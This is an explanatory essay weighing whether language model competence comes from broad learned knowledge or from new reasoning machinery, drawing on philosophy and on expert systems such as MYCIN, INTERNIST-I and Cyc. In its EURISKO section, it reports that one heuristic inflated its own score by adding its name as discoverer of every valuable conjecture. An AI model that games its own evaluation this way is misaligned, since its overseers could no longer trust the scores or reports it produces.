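# Is Language Model Competence Mostly Broad Learned Knowledge or New Reasoning Machinery?

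## The two explanations and the terms needed to compare them

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Such models answer questions, write software and work through mathematical proofs, though nobody programs these abilities individually. Researchers therefore disagree about what a model has acquired when it becomes good at something. The breadth view is that models are competent mainly because they have learned very many simple facts and rules, while the machinery view is that they are competent mainly because they have acquired general inference operations of a new kind.

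In this debate, a rule is a simple link from a recognisable condition to a conclusion or an action, such as expecting "cat" after the words "Curiosity killed the". A heuristic is a learned rule that is right often enough to help but isn't guaranteed to be right. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It learned the heuristic that a ruler in the picture means cancer, because the malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them.

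A general operation, by contrast, is content-independent, meaning that it does not depend on what its inputs are about. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, borrow this distinction between kinds of computation from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. For example, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" works the same way for weather and for tax law. Copying, comparing and filling in a variable are also content-independent.

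A supporter of the breadth view can grant that a model beats most specialists and attribute this to how much it has learned. Mitchell sorts opinion into three camps, which hold that models approximately retrieve memorised training data, rely on many brittle heuristics, or have "world models", which are compressed simulations of how things work. Retrieval and heuristics belong to the breadth view. World models are harder to place, because a model of the solar system only stores knowledge until something uses it, and Mitchell notes that what uses a language model's world model is not well understood. Chain of thought, the text that many models write before they answer, is also hard to place because it could draw on both stored rules and general operations.

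### How a language model works

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Almost all current models are transformers, neural networks that turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers.

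Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". The feed-forward part then uses neurons to process each position separately. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the vector by its own weights, adds up the results and turns the sum into a number called its activation. The higher the activation, the more strongly the neuron adds its own pattern to the vector.

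Training sets the model's weights. An algorithm runs the model on trillions of words of text, compares its predictions with the token that came next, and slightly adjusts every weight to reduce the error. To learn what a part of the trained network does, researchers use ablation, which means switching the part off and seeing which abilities disappear. Millière and Buckner report that a model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects when experimenters erased information about singular and plural from its activations.

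### What each view predicts

If the breadth view is right, skill should grow with the number of regularities a model has learned, and it should grow subject by subject. A model trained on little tax law should be weak at tax law, however well it does in chemistry. Ablating the parts of the model that matter for chemistry should have little effect on its performance in law. Failures should cluster where training data are sparse.

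If the machinery view is right, the model should use the same operation across unrelated subjects. For example, the parts of the network that compare two prices should also compare two temperatures. Ablating those parts should harm reasoning in every subject but spare recall. The model could still name the capital of France, but given two cities' latitudes, it could no longer work out which city lies further north. The model's skill should also carry over to unfamiliar problems.

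None of these tests cleanly separates the two explanations. Sparse training data also hurts a model with excellent reasoning machinery, because the model lacks facts to reason about. Experiments are therefore more informative when the question includes every necessary fact. An ablation that impairs reasoning proves little if it also impairs recall, because damage to something as basic as the recognition of word boundaries would impair both.

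Unfamiliarity is the hardest of these terms to apply. The usual distinction is between interpolation, which means handling cases close to the training examples, and extrapolation, which means handling cases with little or no support in them, but "close" depends on which measure of similarity one chooses. It is also hard to know what a model trained on much of the internet has already seen. Millière and Buckner add that a model can pass a test because the items were in its training text, or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so a single score can mislead in either direction.

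Small changes to a familiar task often reveal more about what a system has learned than a high score does. Mitchell describes a system, older than today's language models, that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Its play then collapsed, which would not have happened if it had a general understanding of paddles and balls.

### Three meanings of "new"

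The machinery view includes the word "new", and people use it for different things.

- **Absent from expert systems.** An expert system is a program that solves problems in one field with rules taken from human specialists. Its inference engine is the part that chooses, matches and applies the rules, and it stays the same when the rules change. Attention, which blends information from many tokens in graded proportions, has no close counterpart in such an engine. Filling in a variable does.
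- **Learned rather than programmed.** Engineers wrote the inference engines of expert systems by hand. Whatever operations a transformer performs beyond its basic arithmetic, it acquired in training.
- **Able to go beyond the training data.** An operation can be new in the sense that it gives correct results on inputs unlike any the system has met.

An operation can have any one of these properties without the others. A hand-written medical engine could apply its rules to a patient its builders had never heard of, so it had reach even though it hadn't learned those rules. A network that learned variable-filling from text would have learned something programmers had been able to do for decades. A completely new operation might work only on inputs that resemble its training examples.

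If a model has learned an operation that applies to many kinds of problems, then training can at least reproduce the inference engine of earlier programs. That would be strong evidence against the breadth view if the operation accounted for much of the model's competence. The full machinery view also requires a kind of inference that earlier programs lacked, which this finding would not establish.

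### Storing answers or deriving them: a family of 1,000

Take a program that must name the maternal grandmother of any of 1,000 people. (To keep the numbers round, ignore the few at the top of the tree whose mothers nobody recorded.) One design stores every answer as a fact: Ada's maternal grandmother is Clara, and so on, 1,000 entries in all. The other stores who each person's mother is, which also takes 1,000 entries, and adds one rule:

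*If the mother of X is Y, and the mother of Y is Z, then the maternal grandmother of X is Z.*

The letters are variables that an inference engine fills in. Asked about Ada, the engine matches the question to the rule's conclusion and sets X to Ada. It looks for a fact about Ada's mother, finds Beth, and sets Y to Beth. It then looks for Beth's mother, finds Clara, and returns Clara. Nothing in the engine is specific to families, so given facts about firms and their suppliers, and a suitable rule, it will find a supplier's supplier by the same steps.

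The design with the rule needs 1,001 entries plus the engine, while the plain list needs only 1,000, so the rule saves nothing if the program only has to name grandmothers. If it must also name mothers, the plain list grows to 2,000 entries while the other design stays at 1,001. For five generations of mothers, the figures are 5,000 and 1,004. In general, for *g* generations, the list needs 1,000 × *g* entries, and the rules and facts together need 1,000 + (*g* − 1). A learner that meets only one kind of question and has memory to spare gains little from learning the rule.

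The designs also differ in how corrections and deletions affect them. If the record has the wrong mother for Beth, the second design needs one correction, while the list needs one for Beth, one for each of her children, and more for the generations below. Deleting one grandmother fact from the list removes only that answer, but deleting the rule from the second design removes every grandmother answer and leaves every mother answer intact. Researchers look for this kind of pattern when they run ablation experiments on a network.

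### Why rules need something to apply them

Writing the engine down as more rules would not remove the need for machinery, however many rules were added. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why. Achilles has two premises in his notebook: (A) things that are equal to the same are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same. He wants the Tortoise to accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the step from them to Z, and asks Achilles to write that step down as well: (C) if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles does so, and the Tortoise accepts C.

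The Tortoise then asks why A, B and C together should oblige it to accept Z. Achilles has to add another entry, (D) if A and B and C are true, Z must be true, and then an (E) of the same form. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook has about a thousand such steps and Achilles is no closer to getting the Tortoise to accept Z.

Adding another sentence to the notebook can't supply what is missing, because someone still has to make the inference. Allen Newell made the same point about computers in *The Knowledge Level* (1981), where he argued that a data structure by itself is "impotent" and requires an interpreter, by which he meant the whole active system that uses it.

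A language model therefore always has some machinery, and a supporter of the breadth view can accept this. A transformer multiplies, adds and runs attention even before training. A single neuron can also store a simple rule and apply it. Its incoming weights detect the condition, and the pattern it adds to the vector represents the conclusion. A network of such neurons needs no separate mechanism to choose among them. The dispute is about how much more machinery training has built, which Carroll's argument leaves open.

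Reasoning machinery with little knowledge behind it has a poor record. Newell recalls that when Alan Robinson published resolution, a uniform method of logical proof, in 1965, many researchers believed they had a general-purpose reasoning engine. Within about five years it was clear that resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard, or help much with other problems such as planning a robot's actions. This is evidence against one method on the computers of that time, and it doesn't rule out that a general method could do better.

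### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

Good answers to questions, however many, are not logically sufficient to decide between the views. Ned Block devised a machine to show this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every conversation people could type in an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and the conversations have a time limit. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and prints the fourth.

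The machine would converse sensibly about anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the cleverness in its answers comes from the programmers who thought of them. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, but his example also shows that two systems can give the same answer to every question while one infers and the other looks things up.

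Block considers the objection that his machine is far too big. By a rough estimate, it would have to store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. That is a fair reply about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't help explain a real model, which has to fit inside real computers.

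In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque examined size with a simpler task. A person who cannot add sits in a room and uses a book, Book A, to find the sums of lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has a chapter for each possible first number, a section for each possible second number, and so on down to the stored total. It needs 10^200 entries, while Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. A smaller book with 10^20 totals, about the most anyone could then store, would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing a random list.

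Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures. One looks up a pair of digits in the table. Another uses that lookup to add a digit to a three-digit number, and a third repeats the addition down a column of twenty digits. The last moves through the columns from right to left, carrying as it goes. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, whether or not they know it is called adding.

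Behaviour can therefore rule out pure storage if the questions are drawn at random from a set too large to store. Language models pass that test in at least a weak form. Millière and Buckner point out that the models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount, so they are not literally Block's machine.

But there are many possibilities between Book A and Book B. A system could add using thousands of partial rules, each of which works for some family of sums, and do well on random lists without any single procedure for addition. Block suggested a simpler way to fake conversation, combining a modest number of stored exchanges with a "bag of tricks" like the one in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which passed for a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords such as "father".

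Some philosophers think Block was too quick to reject behaviour as a criterion of intelligence. Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner process. Even if that is right, a test only samples a model's possible behaviour, and many different mechanisms could produce the same sample.

### Number, generality and reuse

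Looking inside a model has its own difficulty, because almost anything can be described as "a collection of rules" if the collection can be as large as one likes. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, possible inputs that are exactly 1,000 tokens long. For each input, one could write a rule that gives the probabilities of the next token after that exact text. The full list of rules would describe the model perfectly on those inputs, whatever went on inside it, even if it reasoned flawlessly.

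Counting only operations can also lead to the opposite mistake. Block's machine uses one operation, searching a list for a match, on every subject, so this count would class it as general machinery.

Philosophers have discussed this problem before. *Does Every Physical System Compute?* discusses the claim that a piece of the Berlin Wall runs Microsoft Word, which follows if an object performs every computation that somebody can map onto it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives a less extreme example, in which equations from physics correctly describe a cyclist rounding a corner, though the cyclist need not know any of them.

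A description of how a model was trained can mislead in a similar way. Because training rewards a model for predicting tokens, someone might infer that it only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy."

One remedy is to require that the items in the description correspond to parts of the system. The philosopher Jane Heal (1994) sets out such an account of people's tacit knowledge of a theory. Each separate proposition must have a separate, causally active element inside the person, and the causal pattern among these elements must match the logical pattern of the theory. One can check for this by deleting an element. The two family-tree programs can give the same answers about grandmothers, but deleting an element has different effects in each, so only one of them contains the rule.

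The breadth view and the machinery view make testable claims about the number, generality and reuse of a model's working parts. Number is how many separate parts the model needs for a task, generality is the range of inputs each part handles, and reuse is how many unrelated tasks depend on the same part. The breadth view is right to the extent that the parts are many, narrow and each tied to one subject. The machinery view gains support if a few parts each handle a wide range of inputs and are used in different subjects, and it gains the most if those parts are unlike anything in earlier programs.

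These are matters of degree, and they can differ between parts of a single skill. Book B has a narrow table of a hundred sums and a general procedure that uses the table at every step, and both seem to help explain how it adds. The answer may also vary from task to task. For example, researchers who examined a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello described what they found as a "bag of heuristics".

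Researchers have to find the parts of a trained network before they can count them. The builders of expert systems and of Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, didn't have to do this because they wrote the knowledge base (the collection of facts and rules) separately from the inference engine. They could change one without changing the other.

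## Expert systems: how much came from the rules and how much from the inference engine

Researchers at Stanford University came to attribute a program's performance mostly to its knowledge while building a chemistry program called DENDRAL. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, and Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, started the project in the mid-1960s. DENDRAL used measurements of an unknown organic compound to work out which atoms in the molecule were bonded to each other. The main measurements came from a mass spectrometer, which bombards a sample with electrons and measures the resulting fragments.

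At the time, most AI researchers thought a program's power came from its reasoning methods. DENDRAL faced too many possible molecules for any general method to manage. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the figures for the compound C20H43N. Each row of the table adds one source of information to those above it.

| Information the program used | Candidate structures left |
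|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Heuristics for reading the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum | 1 |

When only one structure is left, it no longer matters how well a program searches. Lenat and Feigenbaum note that engineers could have tried to make a blind search 43 million times faster, perhaps with 43 million processors by 1995. But in 1965 it was already possible to ask chemists how they avoided the search and write down their answers.

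The table is weaker evidence than it looks. The last step, from about a million structures to one, depended on rules for reading an NMR spectrum, which are useless without a spectrum of the sample. The program therefore gained data about the molecule as well as knowledge of chemistry. It also needed machinery to generate candidate structures. And DENDRAL kept more of its knowledge in program code than in rules, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984). That made it hard to change the knowledge without changing other parts of the program.

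### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

The same laboratory's next well-known program, MYCIN, kept knowledge and inference apart on purpose. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, built it in the 1970s with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen and others. It advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. One of them, which Shortliffe quotes in *Details of the Consultation System*, runs roughly as follows:

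*If the identity of the organism is not known with certainty, and it is Gram-negative (a result of a staining test), and it is rod-shaped, and it is aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.*

MYCIN used such rules by backward chaining, which means starting from the question and working back to the data:

1. The engine takes a goal, such as finding the class of an organism from the patient's blood.
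2. It looks up every rule whose conclusion bears on that goal, including the rule above.
3. It turns each condition of the rule into a new goal. If the condition is a laboratory result, such as the stain, the program asks the doctor. If it is something the program has to infer, the engine looks for rules that conclude it and repeats the process with their conditions.
4. If the conditions hold, the engine records the conclusion and its number. It then tries the other rules for the same goal, because most rules are uncertain and another may add evidence for or against.

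A doctor using MYCIN saw only the program's questions, typically 50 or 60 per consultation. In *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the program asks whether the patient has had persistent headaches or other neurological symptoms, and then whether a physician has observed signs such as a stiff neck or seizures. The doctor answers yes to both, and the program associates the spinal fluid cultures with meningitis.

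The four steps are very simple, and none is specific to medicine. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports some surprise that a well-known method was adequate for expert-level reasoning. MYCIN tried every relevant rule, so working forward from the data instead of backward chaining would have led to the same conclusions and equally good advice. Backward chaining mainly affected which questions the doctor had to answer.

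The program sometimes asked for needless information, and the builders partly fixed this by adding knowledge. For example, if the last of a rule's several conditions was that the patient was pregnant, the program could pursue all the earlier conditions for a male patient before finding that the rule could not apply. The builders added a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which the program applied as soon as it learned the patient's sex, and a check for conditions already known to be false.

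### How MYCIN combined evidence

The 0.8 in the rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). It measures how much the evidence should change one's belief in the conclusion. For supporting evidence, it is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a finding raises the probability of a disease from 0.2 to 0.6, the doubt falls by half, from 0.8 to 0.4, so the factor is 0.5.

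A rule's conditions can also be uncertain. The engine multiplies the lowest certainty factor among the conditions by the rule's own factor. If the doctor is sure about the stain and the shape but gives "aerobic" only 0.7, the rule above supports its conclusion with a factor of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

When two rules support the same conclusion, the engine combines their factors with this formula:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

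For factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The first rule falls 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. Taking the rules in the other order gives 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.8. A third rule with a factor of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9.

The formula treats each rule as separate evidence, which causes problems when many weak rules apply. Ten rules with a factor of 0.1 combine to give about 0.65, and 22 of them exceed 0.9, even if they all rest on nearly the same observation. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, says that this never became a serious problem in MYCIN's field but that other fields might need a different formula. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later showed that belief networks, which use probability theory to represent uncertain relationships, overcome many of the limitations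 of certainty factors.

MYCIN originally kept one total for the evidence supporting a hypothesis and another for the evidence against it, and subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999. A single opposing rule with a certainty factor of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just under the 0.2 at which the program stopped treating a hypothesis as believable. This occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions. Bill van Melle, a graduate student in the group, improved the program without changing its rules, by making the inference engine divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller total. With the new formula, the same evidence gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or 0.995.

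### Changing the rules and keeping the engine

Van Melle had already tested whether the engine was as general as its builders thought. In 1974 he replaced the medical rules with fifteen rules for diagnosing car horn faults, which he wrote from a Pontiac service manual. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* gives an example: if the horn does not work, the relay clicks when someone presses the button, and a test lamp on a particular wire stays dark, then replace the relay. The engine could use these rules as it had used the medical ones. The exercise also revealed a few places where the code was specific to medicine, such as programmers' occasional use of "organism" to mean "cause".

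MYCIN with its rules removed became EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN". Builders added rules about lung-function tests, blood-clotting disorders, tax, and the structural analysis of buildings and other objects. They also rebuilt MYCIN on EMYCIN.

The EMYCIN programs all used the same engine, so the rules explain why one could advise on blood clots and another on structures. This does not show what percentage of their competence came from each part, and there may be no such percentage, since neither the rules nor the engine can do anything without the other.

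EMYCIN was also limited in ways that had little to do with subject matter. It suited problems like diagnosis, in which a program weighs a fixed body of evidence for and against the items on a list, such as MYCIN's list of 120 organisms. It was poorly suited to planning and construction, in which the program has to put a solution together. To plan treatment, for example, MYCIN had to find a combination of drugs that met several constraints at once, and the programmers wrote special procedures for this because ordinary rules handled it poorly. The group also abandoned the EMYCIN approach when building two later medical programs that needed tight control over the order of steps. These tasks required other machinery rather than more rules of the same kind.

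### Blurring the numbers

Specialists had to choose hundreds of certainty factors for MYCIN's rules. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact values mattered. They rounded every factor in the rules to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They then used ten meningitis cases to check whether MYCIN listed the same organisms and recommended the same treatment as before.

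| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with different organisms (of 10) | Cases with different treatment (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Treatment hardly changed until the scale was reduced to the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and even then it stayed the same in seven cases. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons. MYCIN's chains of inference were short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so errors had little chance to build up. One drug also works against many organisms, so a program can get the organism wrong and the treatment right. That last reason is specific to antibiotics and would not carry over to, say, the car horn.

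On the coarsest scale, many weak rules would have stopped contributing anything, because factors near 0.2 were among the most common in the rule set and ordinary rounding turns 0.2 into 0 when the next value up is 0.5. The results fit the idea that a rule's presence mattered more than its exact weight, though there were only ten cases. They are weaker evidence about the engine, because Clancey and Cooper did not change the combining formula or the backward chaining.

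In 1976 Shortliffe wrote a memo with five alternatives to the formula and recommended that the group carefully consider one that also used the prior probability of each disease. The group never implemented it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN's decisions were already good.

### MYCIN against specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a blinded evaluation of how good MYCIN's prescriptions were. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases, which had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial ones. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions without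 knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

The outside specialists found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their ratings. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, and the best of them got 62.5%. The fellow got 60%, the actual treatment 57.5%, the resident 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN, three of the five faculty members and the actual treatment never failed to cover a treatable organism.

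This is good evidence that MYCIN performed at a specialist's level on such cases, but not that it outperformed the specialists. Across ten patients, it received only two more acceptable ratings than the best faculty member, 52 to 50. The raters also disagreed with each other. MYCIN lost credit on one case because half of them wanted a second drug alongside penicillin, while the other half prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had.

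The specialists' ratings were almost twice as high as the student's, though both presumably had the same basic ability to reason. Specialist knowledge is the obvious explanation, although years of practice may also change how doctors reason.

Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's success largely to its detailed and up-to-date knowledge, which for meningitis was more comprehensive than most physicians'. They also credit its systematic approach. A doctor may overlook a rare disease, but MYCIN considered every disease for which it had relevant rules. The inference engine provided this thoroughness through simple repetition.

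### A wider field: INTERNIST-I and MAI-DxO

INTERNIST-I, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, covered general internal medicine, a much broader field than meningitis. It used hand-written profiles of about 500 diseases. Each profile listed findings, with one number for how strongly a finding suggests the disease and another for how often the disease produces it. The engine gave a disease points for the findings it explained and subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings the disease did not explain.

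In *INTERNIST-I, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (1982), Miller, Pople and Myers tested the program on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 43 confirmed diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-I found 25 of them, the clinicians who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal found 35. Miller and his co-authors judged the program too unreliable for clinical use, partly because it could not reason about anatomy or about the order of events in time. Those weaknesses suggest that a large stock of disease profiles and a simple scoring method were no longer enough in a field as broad as internal medicine.

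MAI-DxO, a recent diagnostic system built on large language models, does far better on cases from the same journal. Microsoft published a study of it in *Science* in October 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On the journal cases, which were very hard, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

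The two tests were different, so comparing 25 out of 43 (58%) with 83% doesn't measure progress. The 1982 test counted separate diagnoses, several to a case, and its users entered the findings from the published record, whereas MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask. Doctors found 65% of the diagnoses in the 1982 study and solved 36% of the hard cases in the 2026 one, a gap that probably reflects the change in test rather than a decline in doctors' ability.

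Even identical tests would not have shown what caused the improvement, because knowledge, learning and inference all changed at once. Physicians wrote INTERNIST-I's profiles by hand, while MAI-DxO's models learned medicine in training, from far more text than INTERNIST-I's builders could have turned into profiles. Feigenbaum described a similar change at a meeting that appears in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019). He called a doctor's rules, packaged with the doctor's judgement, a "gold bar" and labelled examples "gold dust", and said a program needs perhaps 100,000 of those examples. For inference, INTERNIST-I added up points, while MAI-DxO runs transformers that can also choose the next test.

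A more informative experiment would change one of the three. For example, researchers could have a language model write thousands of disease profiles and run INTERNIST-I's scoring method on them. If the score came close to MAI-DxO's, that would favour the breadth view. If it stayed near the 1982 level, knowledge alone would not explain the gain.

### The Knowledge Principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum based their Knowledge Principle on DENDRAL, MYCIN and the thousands of expert systems that followed. The principle is that a system is highly competent "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". The word "specific" matters because they thought that only a small part of what an expert knows could be made general enough to work across fields without losing most of its power.

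They also made a bolder claim, that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated control structure that is still unknown. They called this the "Knowledge Is All There Is Hypothesis". In their view, strategies such as analogy and generalisation are themselves knowledge, which a standard evaluator can apply. The hypothesis is close to the breadth view, and it is consistent with Carroll's point about the Tortoise because the evaluator stays outside the list of rules.

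They also sketched how performance should rise as a program gains knowledge of a task. The curve has three thresholds:

- **Well-formedness.** Below this point the program does not have enough knowledge even to state the problem properly.
- **Competence.** Up to this point each new piece of knowledge brings a larger gain than the last. The program then performs like a typical practitioner.
- **Total expertise.** Between competence and this point, new rules still help, but mostly with rare cases. Past it, further knowledge brings even less.

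They estimate that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to reach competence with only 50 to 1,000 if–then rules, and that as many again would take it much of the way to total expertise. MYCIN, with about 500 rules, falls within that range. The estimate is based on experience with real programs, but none of the points on the curve were measured. To test the curve, someone would have to add rules to a program a few at a time, score it after each addition and see whether the gains first grow and then shrink.

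Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed that a fast enough machine might reach a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess, without much knowledge. They expected knowledge to help more than speed on harder problems, where the number of possibilities grows exponentially and a faster machine gains only a constant factor.

### What success in narrow fields can establish

The record shows that a simple engine was enough for certain tasks. *Major Lessons from This Work* claims only this, and notes that "sufficiency is a weak claim". The Knowledge Principle follows only if those tasks were typical, and they were not. MYCIN's builders chose theirs partly to increase the chance of success. Their conditions for a suitable EMYCIN problem included a list of possible answers fixed in advance, a limited vocabulary, and a scope narrow enough for people to write the rules in a reasonable time. Programs that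 meet these conditions will naturally suggest that simple engines are enough.

Knowledge and inference are also harder to separate than a diagram of an expert system suggests. Suppose a specialist knows that A causes A1, that A1 causes A2, and that A2 is a sign of B. If doctors never measure A1 or A2, the specialist may give the program the rule "if A, then B". The engine then takes one step instead of the specialist's three. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves mention that people often regard knowledge as "compiled search". So part of what looks like the power of rules is reasoning that a person did beforehand, much as the programmers did all the thinking for Block's conversation machine. Similarly, the text that language models learn from is full of conclusions that people have already worked out.

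MYCIN's users also did some of the reasoning. A doctor had to examine the patient, decide what counted as an abnormal sign, and judge whether an earlier dose had been "adequate". MYCIN also relied on its users for common sense. As a joke, the computer scientist John McCarthy told it that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and it accepted the answer.

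Expert systems tended to fail abruptly when a case fell outside their rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe a program that schedules machines on a factory floor. If somebody accidentally drilled a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would see that the machine could still cut large parts, but not small ones that might fall through the hole, even if they had never imagined such an accident. A typical expert system could not adapt, because its builders had described the machine at only one level of detail.

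The example fits both views. The program lacks facts about holes, plates and falling objects, and it also lacks a way to notice which of those facts matter in the current situation. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought such programs mainly lacked knowledge. They proposed the Breadth Hypothesis, that a program in an unexpected situation needs to fall back on general knowledge and analogies to distant fields. Lenat had already begun to write that knowledge down in Cyc.

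## Cyc: writing common sense by hand

Lenat started Cyc (from "encyclopedia") in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He wanted to write down the ordinary knowledge that adults take for granted, in a form a computer could reason with. Copeland's *CYC* puts the initial budget at $50 million. The work went on for four decades and is the most determined attempt so far to produce general competence by adding knowledge by hand.

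According to the Breadth Hypothesis, Cyc would need general knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once, and the ability to draw analogies to distant fields. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives the example of a doctor who runs out of ideas, thinks of the disease as an enemy, and asks how an army would contain it.

They planned for Cyc to do this mechanically. The knowledge base would record that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If it had a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within but no medical counterpart, the program would propose one and make most of the substitutions itself. A larger knowledge base would offer more analogies, so each new piece of knowledge should be easier to add than the last.

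### What Lenat concluded from EURISKO

Lenat's earlier programs had convinced him that a learning program stalls if it starts with too little knowledge. His doctoral project, AM (the Automated Mathematician, 1976), began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. One heuristic was to try a more general version of any concept with very few examples. AM kept a list of tasks, always did the highest-scoring one, and used its heuristics to create new concepts and tasks. It rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. After that, it found little of interest. AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, and Lenat estimated that the number of interesting discoveries was roughly proportional to the number of heuristics he had supplied.

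His next program, EURISKO, could also invent and change heuristics. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a *Traveller* tournament, in which each player designs a fleet of warships within a fixed budget. Most players brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, mostly slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. One heuristic it had found was to choose values that were almost extreme. EURISKO won, and after the organisers changed the rules, it won again in 1982.

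Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%, because he removed bad heuristics every morning. One of these had reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers for every valuable conjecture.

EURISKO ran out of useful discoveries too. Lenat decided that people avoid this because they know so much that they can always find another analogy. The economist Robin Hanson, on the blog Overcoming Bias, takes the lesson to be that architecture (how a program is organised) is overrated, and that AIs learn slowly "mainly because they know so little".

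That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A program that stops learning may lack knowledge or have a poor method of learning, and EURISKO's history fits both explanations. Lenat's own account of AM points to a third possible problem, the form of the knowledge rather than the amount. AM's concepts were short Lisp programs, and a small change to such a program often produces another meaningful mathematical function. Similar changes to a heuristic usually produced nonsense. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that AM's control structure was probably more complicated than Lenat had described, so outsiders could not tell how much the heuristics had contributed. There was no ablation to help measure that contribution.

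Lenat had a separate argument for writing the knowledge by hand. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, asks who "they" refers to in two sentences about police arresting demonstrators, one "because they feared violence" and the other "because they advocated violence". To answer, a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators. A program therefore needs common sense before it can learn by reading, so it can't get that common sense from text. Lenat's solution was to "prime the pump" with about a million handwritten assertions, after which Cyc would learn the rest from text.

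### What an assertion looks like

The team first planned to encode encyclopedia articles, then realised that it needed the knowledge encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. Lenat's examples include that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

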